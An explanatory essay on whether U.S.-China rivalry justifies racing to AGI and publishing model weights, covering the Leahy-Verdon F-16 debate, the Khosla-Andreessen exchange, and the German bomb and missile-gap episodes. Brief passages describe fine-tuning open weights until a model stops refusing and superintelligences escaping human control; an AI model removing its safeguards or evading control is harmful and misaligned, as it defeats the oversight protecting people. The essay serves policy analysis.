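# Does geopolitical competition justify faster AI development and the open release of powerful technology?

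## The argument that rivals make slowing down costly

States are competing to develop artificial intelligence, above all the United States and China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. Its goal would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. Some researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all such work, to follow soon after. Proposals of this kind rest on the race argument, which is that a state should develop AI fast because a rival will otherwise gain a dangerous advantage.

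The same rivalry also comes up in debates about whether to publish powerful technology. An engineer who designs a fighter plane, or a company that trains an AI model, can keep the work secret or release it to anyone, and people on both sides cite what a rival would do.

### Five premises

Two opponents of the race argument have laid out its structure with some care. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find four assumptions underneath it. AGI is technically feasible soon. Whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage. And some other actor is already racing, or probably will. A slightly longer list brings out two steps that the four assumptions leave in the background:

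1. Someone will build the technology, whatever one's own country does.
2. Being first confers a large and lasting advantage.
3. The rival is racing, or soon will be.
4. The rival's victory would be much worse than one's own.
5. Speed does not add enough risk to cancel the gain.

Premises 2 to 4 restate Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's premises, with "decisive" changed to "large and lasting" so that the list also fits older technologies. Premise 1 is stronger than theirs. They claim that the technology is feasible, which is a claim about engineering, while premise 1 says that somebody will go ahead regardless, which is a claim about governments, investors and researchers. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, holds the stronger view. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that such systems almost emerge by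 themselves from enough data and computation.

The case for premise 2 rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps. At some point AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, so progress is no longer limited by the pace of human experts. Better systems then do better research, which produces still better systems. A rival six months behind may stay six months behind, but if each half-year brings more progress than the last, the gap in capability keeps growing. The leader then applies its advantage to missile defences that weaken a nuclear deterrent, cyberattacks that disable retaliation, and coordinated swarms of drones. Amadori and colleagues point out that all of this assumes the developers keep control of their systems.

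A weaker version of premise 2 would be only that the leader gets richer and better armed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count that as a race, because it has no finishing line (nobody speaks of a race to a particular GDP) and the loser may catch up. Much of the urgency in the race argument comes from the belief that second place is permanent, so that urgency does not carry over to an argument for ordinary economic competitiveness.

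People assert premise 3 more confidently than the evidence warrants. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, though it might start if it came to believe that the United States was.

Premise 4 has a self-interested form and a moral form. The self-interested form is that any state would rather not be dominated by another. This is easy to accept, but it applies equally to Beijing and Washington, so it gives an outsider no reason to prefer either. The moral form adds that one side's victory would be better for the world than the other's, usually on the ground that a liberal democracy is less likely to use its dominance for repression. Anyone using the race argument to persuade a Brazilian official or a Swiss researcher needs the moral form.

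Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the substance of premise 5 as supporting argument, not as one of the four assumptions. Two of the considerations they report bear on it. First, if safe AGI would cure diseases and speed up growth, people gain by having it sooner. Second, research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their designers and users intend, may depend on capable systems, both as objects of study and as research assistants, in which case slowing AI would slow safety work too. Premise 5 should be a separate premise because the other four do not establish the conclusion without it. A government could believe that a rival is racing and that the rival's victory would be terrible, and still judge that the extra speed was not worth the added risk of war or of losing control over AI.

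### Do not stop, do not slow, speed up

Three different recommendations travel under the name of the race argument, and they need different amounts of support.

"Do not stop" is the easiest conclusion to support. A country that halts for good will eventually fall behind even a slow rival, so premises 1, 2 and 4 are nearly enough. "Do not slow" also requires that the country's lead be too short for it to slow down and stay ahead. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, discusses actors with longer leads in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Such an actor can slow down and use the time for safety without falling behind, which he calls "burning a lead". With a twelve-month lead, for example, it would still be ahead after a six-month delay. "Speed up" requires even more than "do not slow". The extra speed has to achieve something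 that the present pace would not, and premise 5 has to hold for the added risk of going faster as well as for the risk already accepted.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as a state letting the aim of reaching AGI first drive its decisions about AI. They conclude that such a state would prioritize avoiding rules that slow its own developers and trying to slow its competitor's. These priorities are easy to separate, since a government can restrict exports of advanced chips to a rival without hurrying its own companies.

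Writers often move from one recommendation to the next without saying so. Amodei calls "the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology" untenable, partly because authoritarian countries would continue if companies in democracies held back. That risk is a serious reason against a long halt. It is a weaker reason against a six-month delay by a country that is a year ahead, and it is no reason to accelerate.

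One well-known proposal is to speed up first and slow down later. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to compete hard for a healthy lead, parts of which it could later "cash in" to get safety right. The plan depends on the leader slowing down when the time comes, even though it would still have a rival behind it and the same fears would remain.

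### Slowing alone and slowing together

The race argument is strongest against a unilateral slowdown, in which one company or country slows down while its rivals do not. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear this would give China the lead in frontier models, the most capable models in existence at a given time. Burning a lead, which means slowing down only until rivals catch up, gives up less than dropping out of the race. Carlsmith's doubt about dropping out concerns safety as much as power, because those who stay in the race would keep producing the risk that the cautious party wanted to avoid.

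Even so, a slowdown may shrink the leader's advantage by less than the length of the delay. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to use. One such use is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If much of a rival's progress comes from distillation, a pause by the leader slows the rival too.

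In a coordinated slowdown, rivals slow down together under an agreement, and each side can check that the other is complying. If the rival slows too, premise 3 is false for as long as the agreement holds, and the question becomes whether such an agreement is possible. Amodei doubts it is, because he sees no meaningful way to enforce one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Their draft centres on verification because the parties do not trust each other.

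Carlsmith argues that limits on hardware would be easier to verify than limits on algorithms. Advanced chips come from a handful of companies and large data centres draw a great deal of power, which gives inspectors something to look for, while better algorithms leave far fewer traces. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, a cheat with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years, to make up the difference. With a hundredth, it would need about four and a half years. A pause might slow this progress, since fewer people would be working on the problem with fewer chips, but AI systems that do research might speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that an agreement built on controlling hardware could plausibly hold for a few years, but is much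 less confident about decades.

A coordinated slowdown also has drawbacks for whoever is ahead. It can give followers time to catch up, and safety checks on a new model may require the leader to show its design secrets to inspectors from the other side. A supporter of the race argument can therefore object that even an agreement everyone keeps would give up the lead. That objection is narrower than the claim that rivals will cheat, and a government would have to answer it differently.

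### What to publish

A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights, and anyone who wants to run the model needs them. A company can keep the file private and let customers send requests to its computers. It can also release the model as open-weight by posting the file for anyone to download, run and modify.

People often call such models "open source", but the term properly requires more than downloadable weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for models whose essential components, such as weights, code, training data and documentation, anyone is free to use, study, modify and share. The report adds that experts still disagree about which components the term requires. Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama models, for example, but the licence is restrictive and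 Meta has not released the training code.

Rivalry with China gives American companies reasons both to release their models' weights and to withhold them. If a company posts the weights of a strong new model, every laboratory in China can have them within hours to use, study and build on, which is a reason to keep them secret. But a developer in Nairobi who wants to run a model on her own machines will choose the best one available, and if American companies keep theirs closed, the best one may well come from a Chinese company such as DeepSeek or Alibaba. Her software, and whatever others build on it, would then inherit the model's flaws and its maker's choices. Releasing the American model would give her one with American standards and keep the Chinese one from becoming the default.

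Both sides of this trade-off are less certain than they seem. If a company keeps its weights secret, rivals can still catch up through distillation or theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five would stop a determined and well-funded state. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights. If a company publishes its weights, it has no guarantee that anyone will prefer its model.

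Four ideas help in judging what a release would do. The first is dual use. A dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or harmful ones. These often depend on the same capability, so a model that helps design a medicine may also help design a poison.

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. If cheap tools already offer the same abilities, the added risk is small, and much of the case for openness rests on such comparisons. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), however, most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with these baselines, and a comparison on the day of release cannot establish what later modification will make possible. Bengio and colleagues also warn that risk can accumulate, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. To illustrate, if ten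 successive releases each raised some risk by 5 per cent, none would look alarming, but together they would raise it by 63 per cent. Competition makes this worse because developers can always use a rival's release as the new baseline.

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that drawings and documents do not convey, such as knowing how a particular alloy behaves in the furnace or which step in a procedure usually goes wrong. When a technology depends heavily on this knowledge, a published design helps a rival less than it appears to. Model weights are much closer to a finished product than a blueprint is. Someone with suitable chips can run the model without learning how to train one, although improving it still takes skill.

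The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology, once widespread, helps attackers or defenders more. A model that finds flaws in software can help both. Wide release may leave everyone safer, including from the rival, if defenders can repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them. If repairs are slow, wide release does harm even though most users mean well.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

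A company that offers its model only through its own computers can watch for misuse, correct a fault for every customer at once, and withdraw the model. It loses all three abilities if it publishes the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the inability to withdraw access and the inability to monitor use among the distinctive properties of open-weight models.

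An openly released model is hard to withdraw because people can copy it. Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, can delete a file, which deters many casual users. But copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere remain, and a determined person needs only one. The developer can issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who holds a model's weights can train it further on examples of their own choosing until it stops refusing. People have done this to thousands of open-weight text models, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). A judgement about marginal risk therefore has to cover how others may alter the model for as long as copies survive. A company that withholds its weights this year can still publish them next year, when it knows more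 about what the model can do, but it can't take them back once they are published.

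## The 2024 debate about publishing F-16 designs

Nobody can withdraw model weights once they are published, so anyone who wants to keep dangerous models out of circulation has to decide beforehand which ones are too dangerous to publish. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety startup Conjecture, pressed Guillaume Verdon on this in a three-hour debate that the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk released on 3 February 2024. Verdon, a physicist who posts online as Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, a movement in favour of faster technological progress. Leahy used the example of the F-16, an American fighter plane.

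### Leahy and Verdon

Leahy once supported openness in AI. According to the Open Source Initiative's *When hackers take on AI*, he was one of the founders of EleutherAI, a grassroots collective that works to open up AI research. A commenter on the LessWrong post *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate* copied in passages from a machine transcript of the debate. In them Leahy says that he cares about the stewardship of technology in general, not only AI, and that present institutions cannot handle very powerful technology. He compares carrying on regardless to rolling dice that have fatal faces, because someone who keeps rolling and never removes those faces will eventually roll one.

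If each roll of the dice is a new technology with an independent 1 per cent chance of ending civilization, the chance of surviving a hundred rolls is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The chance of surviving three hundred is about 5 per cent. This assumes that the risk stays the same. If people learned enough from each technology to halve the risk of the next, starting from 1 per cent, the total risk would never exceed 2 per cent, however many they developed. The viewer who wrote the notes objects that hardly anyone proposes never to slow down, and that people can stop when a real danger appears. In the debate, Leahy answered this argument by asking how anyone would know when to stop.

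Verdon worked on quantum computing and spent time at Google X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects, before founding a hardware company, Extropic. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), an online conversation from the day after the debate came out, he said that effective accelerationism, usually written "e/acc", grew out of late-night audio chats on Twitter around 2021. He had found the people around him gloomy about the future and wanted to spread a culture of optimism. His explanation is more combative in diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), a transcript in which he says that the ideas of AI "doomers" do more damage than people admit and drive some of those who hold them to depression.

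The name plays on effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. Verdon measures progress by the scope and scale of civilization, and he describes capitalism as an algorithm that moves money towards whatever makes civilization grow. On this view, regulators interfere with an algorithm that already works. He accepts some control from above but wants it to be very light.

### Three chapters of the debate

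In MLStreetTalk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), the nine-and-a-half-minute chapter "Open source F16 designs" falls between two related chapters, "War / global competition" (three and a half minutes) and "Offense vs defense" (eight minutes).

According to *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate*, a viewer's account, Verdon brought up geopolitics. War is a difficult topic for anyone who favours both speed and openness, because a country that needs better technology to keep up with its rivals also has a reason to keep that technology from them. Leahy then asked whether the blueprints for the F-16 should be open-sourced. The viewer, who found Leahy's manner embarrassing, paraphrases him as demanding an answer several times and then saying that he had only wanted to probe Verdon's intuition. Leahy next asked whether an AI that could design an F-16 should be open-sourced.

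Leahy later explained why he asks questions like this, in a post that another commenter copied beneath the notes. Before arguing about whether AGI is dangerous, he asks whether the other person would agree that it should not be open-sourced if it were dangerous. He writes that more than one opponent has said no, and that discussing the danger with them is pointless because it would not change their view on release. If someone says yes, the disagreement is about the danger itself, and they can discuss that.

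The viewer complains that Leahy kept assuming AI will be catastrophic when he had to prove it. This seems unfair to the F-16 questions, since a person can accept a conditional claim without accepting that its condition is true. The complaint is more justified against the debate as a whole. Accepting Leahy's conditional doesn't help anyone judge whether a particular model is dangerous, and by the viewer's count the two men spent only five or ten minutes of three hours discussing that.

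A design may be safe to publish if it helps defenders at least as much as attackers. One commenter contrasted machine guns with engineered viruses. A large government will have a hundred machine guns for every one that a private person can get, so machine guns do not put a society at the mercy of its angriest member. An engineered virus might be cheap to make, but treating each patient takes a great deal of labour and equipment, and often fails.

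### The analogy as an argument

Leahy's two questions suggest a short argument:

1. Some designs should not be public.
2. A sufficiently capable model can produce such designs.
3. Therefore such a model should not be public.

The conclusion does not follow without a further premise, that if a design should not be public, neither should a tool that produces it. Most of the difficulty is in that premise, but the other two are worth testing first.

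Few people deny that some designs should stay secret. According to the viewer's notes, even Verdon granted early in the debate that some technologies might have to be banned. The F-16 is an odd example, though, and even a commenter who thought Leahy was right about everything else said it was not a great one. A private person with the blueprints could not build the plane. Other states with an aircraft industry would benefit from them, so the reason for secrecy is to protect the advantage of the United States and its allies. The recipe for a deadly virus is different, because every government has a reason to want it hidden.

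This matters for AI. If the danger is that a rival state catches up, the United States and China each have a reason to keep their models from the other. If the danger is that a handful of people could kill millions, both governments have a reason to keep such models closed, and something to negotiate about. Leahy's general position is about the danger from small groups, but his F-16 example is about a rival state.

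It is nearly true by definition that a sufficiently capable model can produce such designs, but whether any existing model can is an empirical question. A model's design would also be less proven than a stolen blueprint. The F-16's drawings describe an aircraft that has flown for decades, while a model's drawings might contain a mistake that shows up only in a wind tunnel or a crash, and a buyer without test facilities could not tell. On the other hand, a good enough model could supply some of the practical knowledge that drawings leave out, such as a substitute for an alloy the builder cannot buy or the reason a part keeps cracking. The model might therefore be less useful than the blueprint at first but more useful after a year.

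The missing premise is false as a general rule. University aeronautics departments train people who can design fighters, and their textbooks aren't secret. How close publishing a tool is to publishing a design depends on how much of the design work the tool does. Publishing a model that can produce a working design with a few hours of computing is not very different from publishing the design, while a model that makes an experienced team 10% faster is closer to good drafting software.

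The benefits also differ. Hardly anyone outside an air force has a use for the plans of an F-16, so the public loses almost nothing if they stay secret. A model that could design a fighter could presumably also design airliners, wind turbines and heart valves. Someone who thinks the model does enough good can consistently want the blueprint kept secret and the model released.

Leahy reasonably replies that most of those benefits do not require publishing the weights. Washington has sold F-16s to more than twenty countries and let several allies build them under licence without publishing the designs. Similarly, a company can let people use a model on its own servers and refuse requests for help making weapons. The public then loses the privacy, freedom to modify the model, and independence from the company that come with holding the weights. That is a much smaller loss than having no model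 at all, though it is the one accelerationists mind most.

If a rival will have an equally capable model of its own in a year, keeping the weights closed delays the rival by at most a year. That delay may still be worth having, particularly if defenders use the time, but it falls short of the permanent secrecy the word "blueprint" suggests.

### The reply from concentrated power

Even if the whole argument succeeds, it shows only that the model should not be public. Someone would still have it, and Verdon's case for openness is mainly about who that would be. In a conversation transcribed by AlphaGrowth, he describes a future in which governments and a few large institutions own very capable AI and use it to steer what people think, and people without their own AI cannot resist. He wants to keep the gap in capability between these institutions and everyone else within a reasonable range,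 so he defends open models and opposes both a register of AI chips, which he compares to registering guns, and hardware with a government back door.

He also points to the Second Amendment, which protects Americans' right to bear arms. Citizens do not have the most advanced weapons, he says, but there are enough of them to give a corrupt government trouble. The comparison helps Leahy more than Verdon may have intended, because it works with rifles and does not require anyone to hand out plans for fighter planes. If the aim is to keep the gap within a reasonable range, a government could close the few most dangerous models and leave the rest open. The two men would then be arguing about where to draw the line.

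An accelerationist could reply that AI differs from rifles because having many weaker systems may not make up for their lower quality. A personal assistant two years behind the frontier might be useless against a state's newest system for manipulating opinion. That is possible, but if people are protected only by AI nearly as capable as the state's, somebody has to publish models close to the most capable in existence. Those models are also the most likely to be able to design weapons, so Verdon's argument for release and Leahy's argument against it are both strongest for the same models.

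The argument from balance is also hard to reconcile with the race argument, because publishing a leading model deliberately gives up part of the lead. This can appeal to someone who fears domination by any single power, but usually not to someone who believes the United States must win.

Verdon also replies that markets already make AI safe. He argues that companies would not give computing power to a malicious system and customers would not pay for it, so it would die out. He compares this to the way wolves became dogs. But customers punish products that harm *them*, and someone who downloads a model to hurt strangers has no reason to punish it for working. Another speaker in the same conversation illustrated the general problem with carbon emissions: emitters harm everybody, so even a libertarian can support rules that make them pay. Open weights weaken market discipline further because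 no supplier can cut off a customer who uses the model to hurt others.

George Hotz, a programmer famous for breaking the locks on the iPhone and the PlayStation 3, had made the argument about power more sharply in a 2023 debate with Leahy. He said he feared one person or a small group having superintelligence when he did not, rather than superintelligence itself. He thought that encryption clearly favours the defender and nuclear bombs the attacker, but that it is unclear which side AI favours. He believed his best protection against an AI that tried to manipulate him would be an AI of his own, on his side.

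Leahy agreed that a controllable superintelligence in the hands of a sadist would be horrible, but he thought the world would probably not get that far. He argued that unless someone first solves the technical problem of controlling such systems, nobody will have a superintelligence that works for them. Instead, many superintelligences will fight or cooperate with one another and ignore people. Distributing the weights widely therefore protects against tyranny only if the owners can control their copies. If they can, the important question is whether AI favours attack or defence. Hotz left that question open, and neither he nor Leahy had much evidence on it.

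The worry about concentrated power has continued since these debates. In July 2026 the investor Ben Horowitz was still defending open models for reasons of security, innovation and competition, and asking what happens if a few laboratories come to dominate AI (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026, *Ben Horowitz*).

### Khosla, Andreessen and the Manhattan Project

A month after the F-16 debate, Horowitz's business partner Marc Andreessen had a similar argument on X with another venture capitalist, Vinod Khosla, whose firm had put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019. Elon Musk had just sued OpenAI, partly for no longer publishing its work, and the argument began when Khosla praised the company. Andreessen accused him of lobbying to ban open source. Confino (2024) reports in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* that Khosla replied, "Would you open source the Manhattan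 Project?" Khosla added that AI mattered even more for national security, and that the United States was in an economic war with China that it had to win.

Andreessen replied that if AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943, OpenAI ought to have security vetting, constant internal surveillance and armed guards around the clock. Instead, he wrote, it had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", and a spy could bribe the cleaners to plug USB sticks into laptops. He assumed that China was already downloading all the American laboratories' research and code every night. He then rejected the comparison, calling all of this absurd because "AI isn't nukes, it's math". He argued that companies of every size, independent developers and open-source communities should be free to work on AI, and that the government should not nationalize AI companies.

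The security argument is the stronger part of Andreessen's reply. If a foreign intelligence service can steal a laboratory's work, keeping it secret still withholds it from students, small companies and allies, so the country loses the benefits of sharing without gaining much secrecy. Andreessen offered no evidence for the nightly downloads, which he called an assumption. But Musk said that a state could easily steal OpenAI's work, and Khosla agreed that leading AI companies needed government help with security. Even so, weak security doesn't mean laboratories should publish, since they could improve their security instead.

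"It's math" is a weaker argument than it sounds, because the design of an atomic bomb is also largely physics and mathematics. Most people who read a bomb design can't build one because they have no enriched uranium or plutonium, but someone who downloads a model needs only chips, which are on sale. Being mathematics makes AI easier to copy than a bomb, which is one reason for caution about publishing it. Hotz had made an argument that is harder to answer, that a bomb can only blow up and kill people, whereas intelligence might also cure ageing or settle other planets. Comparing AI to a bomb leaves out these possible benefits.

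Leahy's F-16 example and Khosla's Manhattan Project comparison rest on different assumptions. In Leahy's example, the weapon is one of many things a model might produce, so whether to release a model depends on what it can do, and most models could be released. Khosla treats AI itself as the weapon. He also assumes, as the race argument does, that being first brings an advantage. And he assumes that a secret programme stays secret, although Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project.

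Reilly (2024), an editor at the technology news site The Markup, dismissed the comparison as hype. He wrote that talk of apocalypse makes a company's product sound powerful and attracts investment, while other software is already harming people, such as programs that score applicants for subsidized housing in Los Angeles or predict which Wisconsin pupils will drop out. He is right that investors have a motive to exaggerate, but the motive does not show that they are wrong. A government that fixes a housing algorithm must still decide what to do about model weights.

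Khosla and Leahy both wanted the most capable models kept closed, but they disagreed about speed. Leahy wanted development to slow down because he expected people to lose control of it. Khosla told Andreessen that leading AI "should not be slowed", because hostile states were a far bigger danger. Khosla's position depends heavily on good security. If Andreessen's guess about nightly downloads was even roughly correct, China was getting each American advance too, and going faster would not have lengthened the American lead until the downloads were stopped.

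## The German bomb, the missile gap and Soviet biological weapons

Khosla cited the Manhattan Project as something nobody would publish. It is also the best-known case of a country building a weapon because it thought an enemy was building the same one. The third premise of the race argument is that the rival is racing or soon will be. Governments hide such plans, but for older rivalries, archives and defectors have revealed what the other side was doing. American leaders feared a bomb that Germany was not building, and later Soviet missiles that did not exist. They then signed a ban on biological weapons with the Soviet Union while it was expanding its programme to make them.

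### The German bomb

Refugee physicists such as Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch in Britain and Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard in the United States warned that Germany might build an atomic bomb. In *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) dates the peak of American scientists' fear to mid-1942, when their work changed from asking whether a bomb was possible to trying to build one. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year ahead of the American schedule. Compton had seen no intelligence about German work and was assuming that German physicists were as good as American ones and might have started sooner. That assumption was reasonable in 1942, and it also helped Compton because he wanted the American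 programme to go faster.

The Germans understood the physics about as well as the Americans did, but made the opposite choice at almost the same time. They judged that a bomb would take immense resources that Germany could hardly spare, and that the Americans were very unlikely to succeed either. They continued small-scale reactor research but, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, never organized it into a large industrial programme. Compton and the Germans had each misjudged the other side. The German mistake deserves as much attention as Compton's, because a government that holds back in the belief that nobody can succeed may discover that a rival already has.

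*The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account in Military History Now, argues that the Allies could have known in 1942 how limited the German bomb project was. By that summer, a Norwegian informant had told the British that the heavy water the Germans needed for their reactor experiments was going to only two places, a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig. This is weak evidence, because the American project still consisted largely of university laboratories that summer, and a German spy who traced its supplies would have found much the same thing.

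By the end of 1943 the British had better evidence. They could easily account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, which suggested that he was not running a crash programme, and they saw no sign of construction on an industrial scale. They concluded that the German work was not leading to a bomb and told the Americans. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that a German atomic attack seemed unlikely, but that while definite possibilities remained, "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion".

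Suppose that a German bomb would be a hundred times as bad for the Allies as an unnecessary American project, and that an American bomb would fully deter it. Then the project is worth continuing as long as the chance of a German bomb is above 1 per cent, and spies who report seeing nothing can rarely bring the chance that low. Wellerstein observes that a German bomb was so unacceptable that the mere possibility could justify nearly anything. But the calculation counts only the money and labour the project uses. If the project is itself dangerous, the threshold rises. A project a tenth as bad as the enemy's bomb is worth continuing only if the chance of that bomb is above 10 per cent. Anyone who applies Groves's reasoning to AI has to estimate the danger of going fast as well as the danger of losing.

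Groves also sent the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, to follow the Allied armies across Europe and seize documents, equipment and physicists. Big Think reports that its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, went through captured papers in Strasbourg in November 1944. Using these papers, along with evidence from laboratories, interviews and tests of river water for radioactivity, he concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves seems to have had some doubt until the following spring, when the team had captured the German scientists and their uranium.

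Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in his memoir that he had joined the work only so that the Allies would have a bomb to deter Hitler from using one (quoted in Miller, 2005, *Leaving the Manhatten Project*). When it became evident in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from the same memoir, he adds that Groves had shaken him months earlier by remarking over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat published this four decades after the dinner and did not vouch for the exact words. Wellerstein mentions that Rotblat may also have had other motives for leaving.

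No other scientist left for this reason. When Rotblat asked his colleagues why they had stayed, the most common answer was that they were curious to see whether their calculations would prove correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed with him but feared for their careers. He believed that most had no scruples about the work and were content to let somebody else decide.

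The officials above them had been thinking about other uses for some time. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, told President Roosevelt in June 1943 that the emphasis of the programme would shift if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told congressmen that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing the race in the past tense, but he asked for no less money. Fear of Germany had started the project, but officials had other purposes for it by the time that fear went away. The project continued to a test in July 1945 and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

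Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was learning how the bomb worked. Rotblat recalls that security officers at Los Alamos had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets, and that he easily showed it was fabricated. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the same British delegation, was passing the design to Soviet intelligence. With his help, Soviet engineers copied the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki and tested their version on 29 August 1949. That summer, the CIA had estimated mid-1953 as the most probable date. Historians usually credit espionage with saving a year or two by reducing trial and error in the design. The Soviets still had to obtain uranium ore, build reactors and produce plutonium, which took most of the four years after Nagasaki.

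A supporter of the race argument can say that the Americans were right to race but had the wrong rival in mind. This has some merit, since Stalin did get a bomb and would have been frightening as the only leader with one. But his wartime programme was small, and he made it an all-out effort only after Hiroshima. The American bomb was therefore part of the reason the United States soon had a nuclear rival.

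### The missile gap

An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, can carry a nuclear warhead from Russia to the United States in about half an hour, and in the 1950s nobody could stop one. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket that October to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. In November, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it hurried. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. This difference became known as the missile gap.

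The number 500 came from an earlier mistake about bombers, which the journalist Fred Kaplan describes in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of studies and declassified papers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 long-range bombers of a type they called the Bison. Air Force analysts supposed that the Soviets owned about twice as many. They estimated from the factory's floor space and the rate at which American aircraft plants improved that there could be about 500 by the early 1960s. The historian Timothy Naftali, at a forum transcribed in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, said that the Soviets had flown the same planes past several times, though Kaplan had earlier called this an unconfirmed theory.

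CIA economists found the error by reading the tail numbers in photographs of the planes. The numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, and never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently making Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, so the estimate was about double the real output. This discredited the bomber forecast, but hardly anyone in American intelligence reconsidered the belief behind it, that Moscow wanted a force big enough to destroy America's. The Air Force had calculated that this would take about 500 bombers. When the bombers didn't appear, its analysts applied the same number to missiles.

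The agreed forecasts fell as evidence arrived. The table shows successive estimates of how many Soviet ICBMs would be on launchers in mid-1961, except for the agreed September 1961 figure, which is for that month. The Air Force's last figure is from its dissent in the US State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). The other figures are from Bird and Bird's collection.

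| Date of estimate | Army and Navy | CIA or agreed estimate | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | low end of 140–200 | 140–200 | 185 |
| August 1960 | about 50 | between 50 and 200 | about 200 |
| June 1961 | "a few" | 50–100 | at least 120 |
| September 1961 | joined the agreed estimate | 10–25 | about 50 |

The Soviet Union had four launchers in mid-1961. The agreed forecast of February 1960, made less than eighteen months earlier, was 35 to 50 times too high. The United States had put its first ICBM into service in September 1959 and, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

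Many analysts were badly wrong about the missile gap, partly because they compared the number of missiles the Soviets could build with the number the Americans planned to build. A country can nearly always build more than it plans to. The Pentagon didn't start presenting a forecast of what the Soviets probably would do until January 1960.

Interests mattered too. The Air Force, which could justify more bombers and missiles of its own if the Soviet force was large, gave the highest estimates. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave lower estimates that proved more accurate. Colonel Thomas Lanphier, who told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was missing Soviet missile tests, worked for the company that made the American Atlas missile. None of this proves bad faith. Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defence in 1961, thought the Air Force had honestly misread thin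 data, as he recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*.

Soviet leaders also wanted the Americans to believe in the gap. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs. When his son asked why he was exaggerating, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power. He could check whether the bluff was working because a US Army colonel, William Whalen, was spying for Moscow and had access to the American estimates. In fact, the first Soviet ICBM was a poor weapon that needed enormous support facilities, and its supercooled fuel could not stay in the missile for long. According to Naftali, Khrushchev decided in late 1959 to wait for better missiles and spend more on consumer goods, and Soviet records show that leaders feared an American attack and were not planning one.

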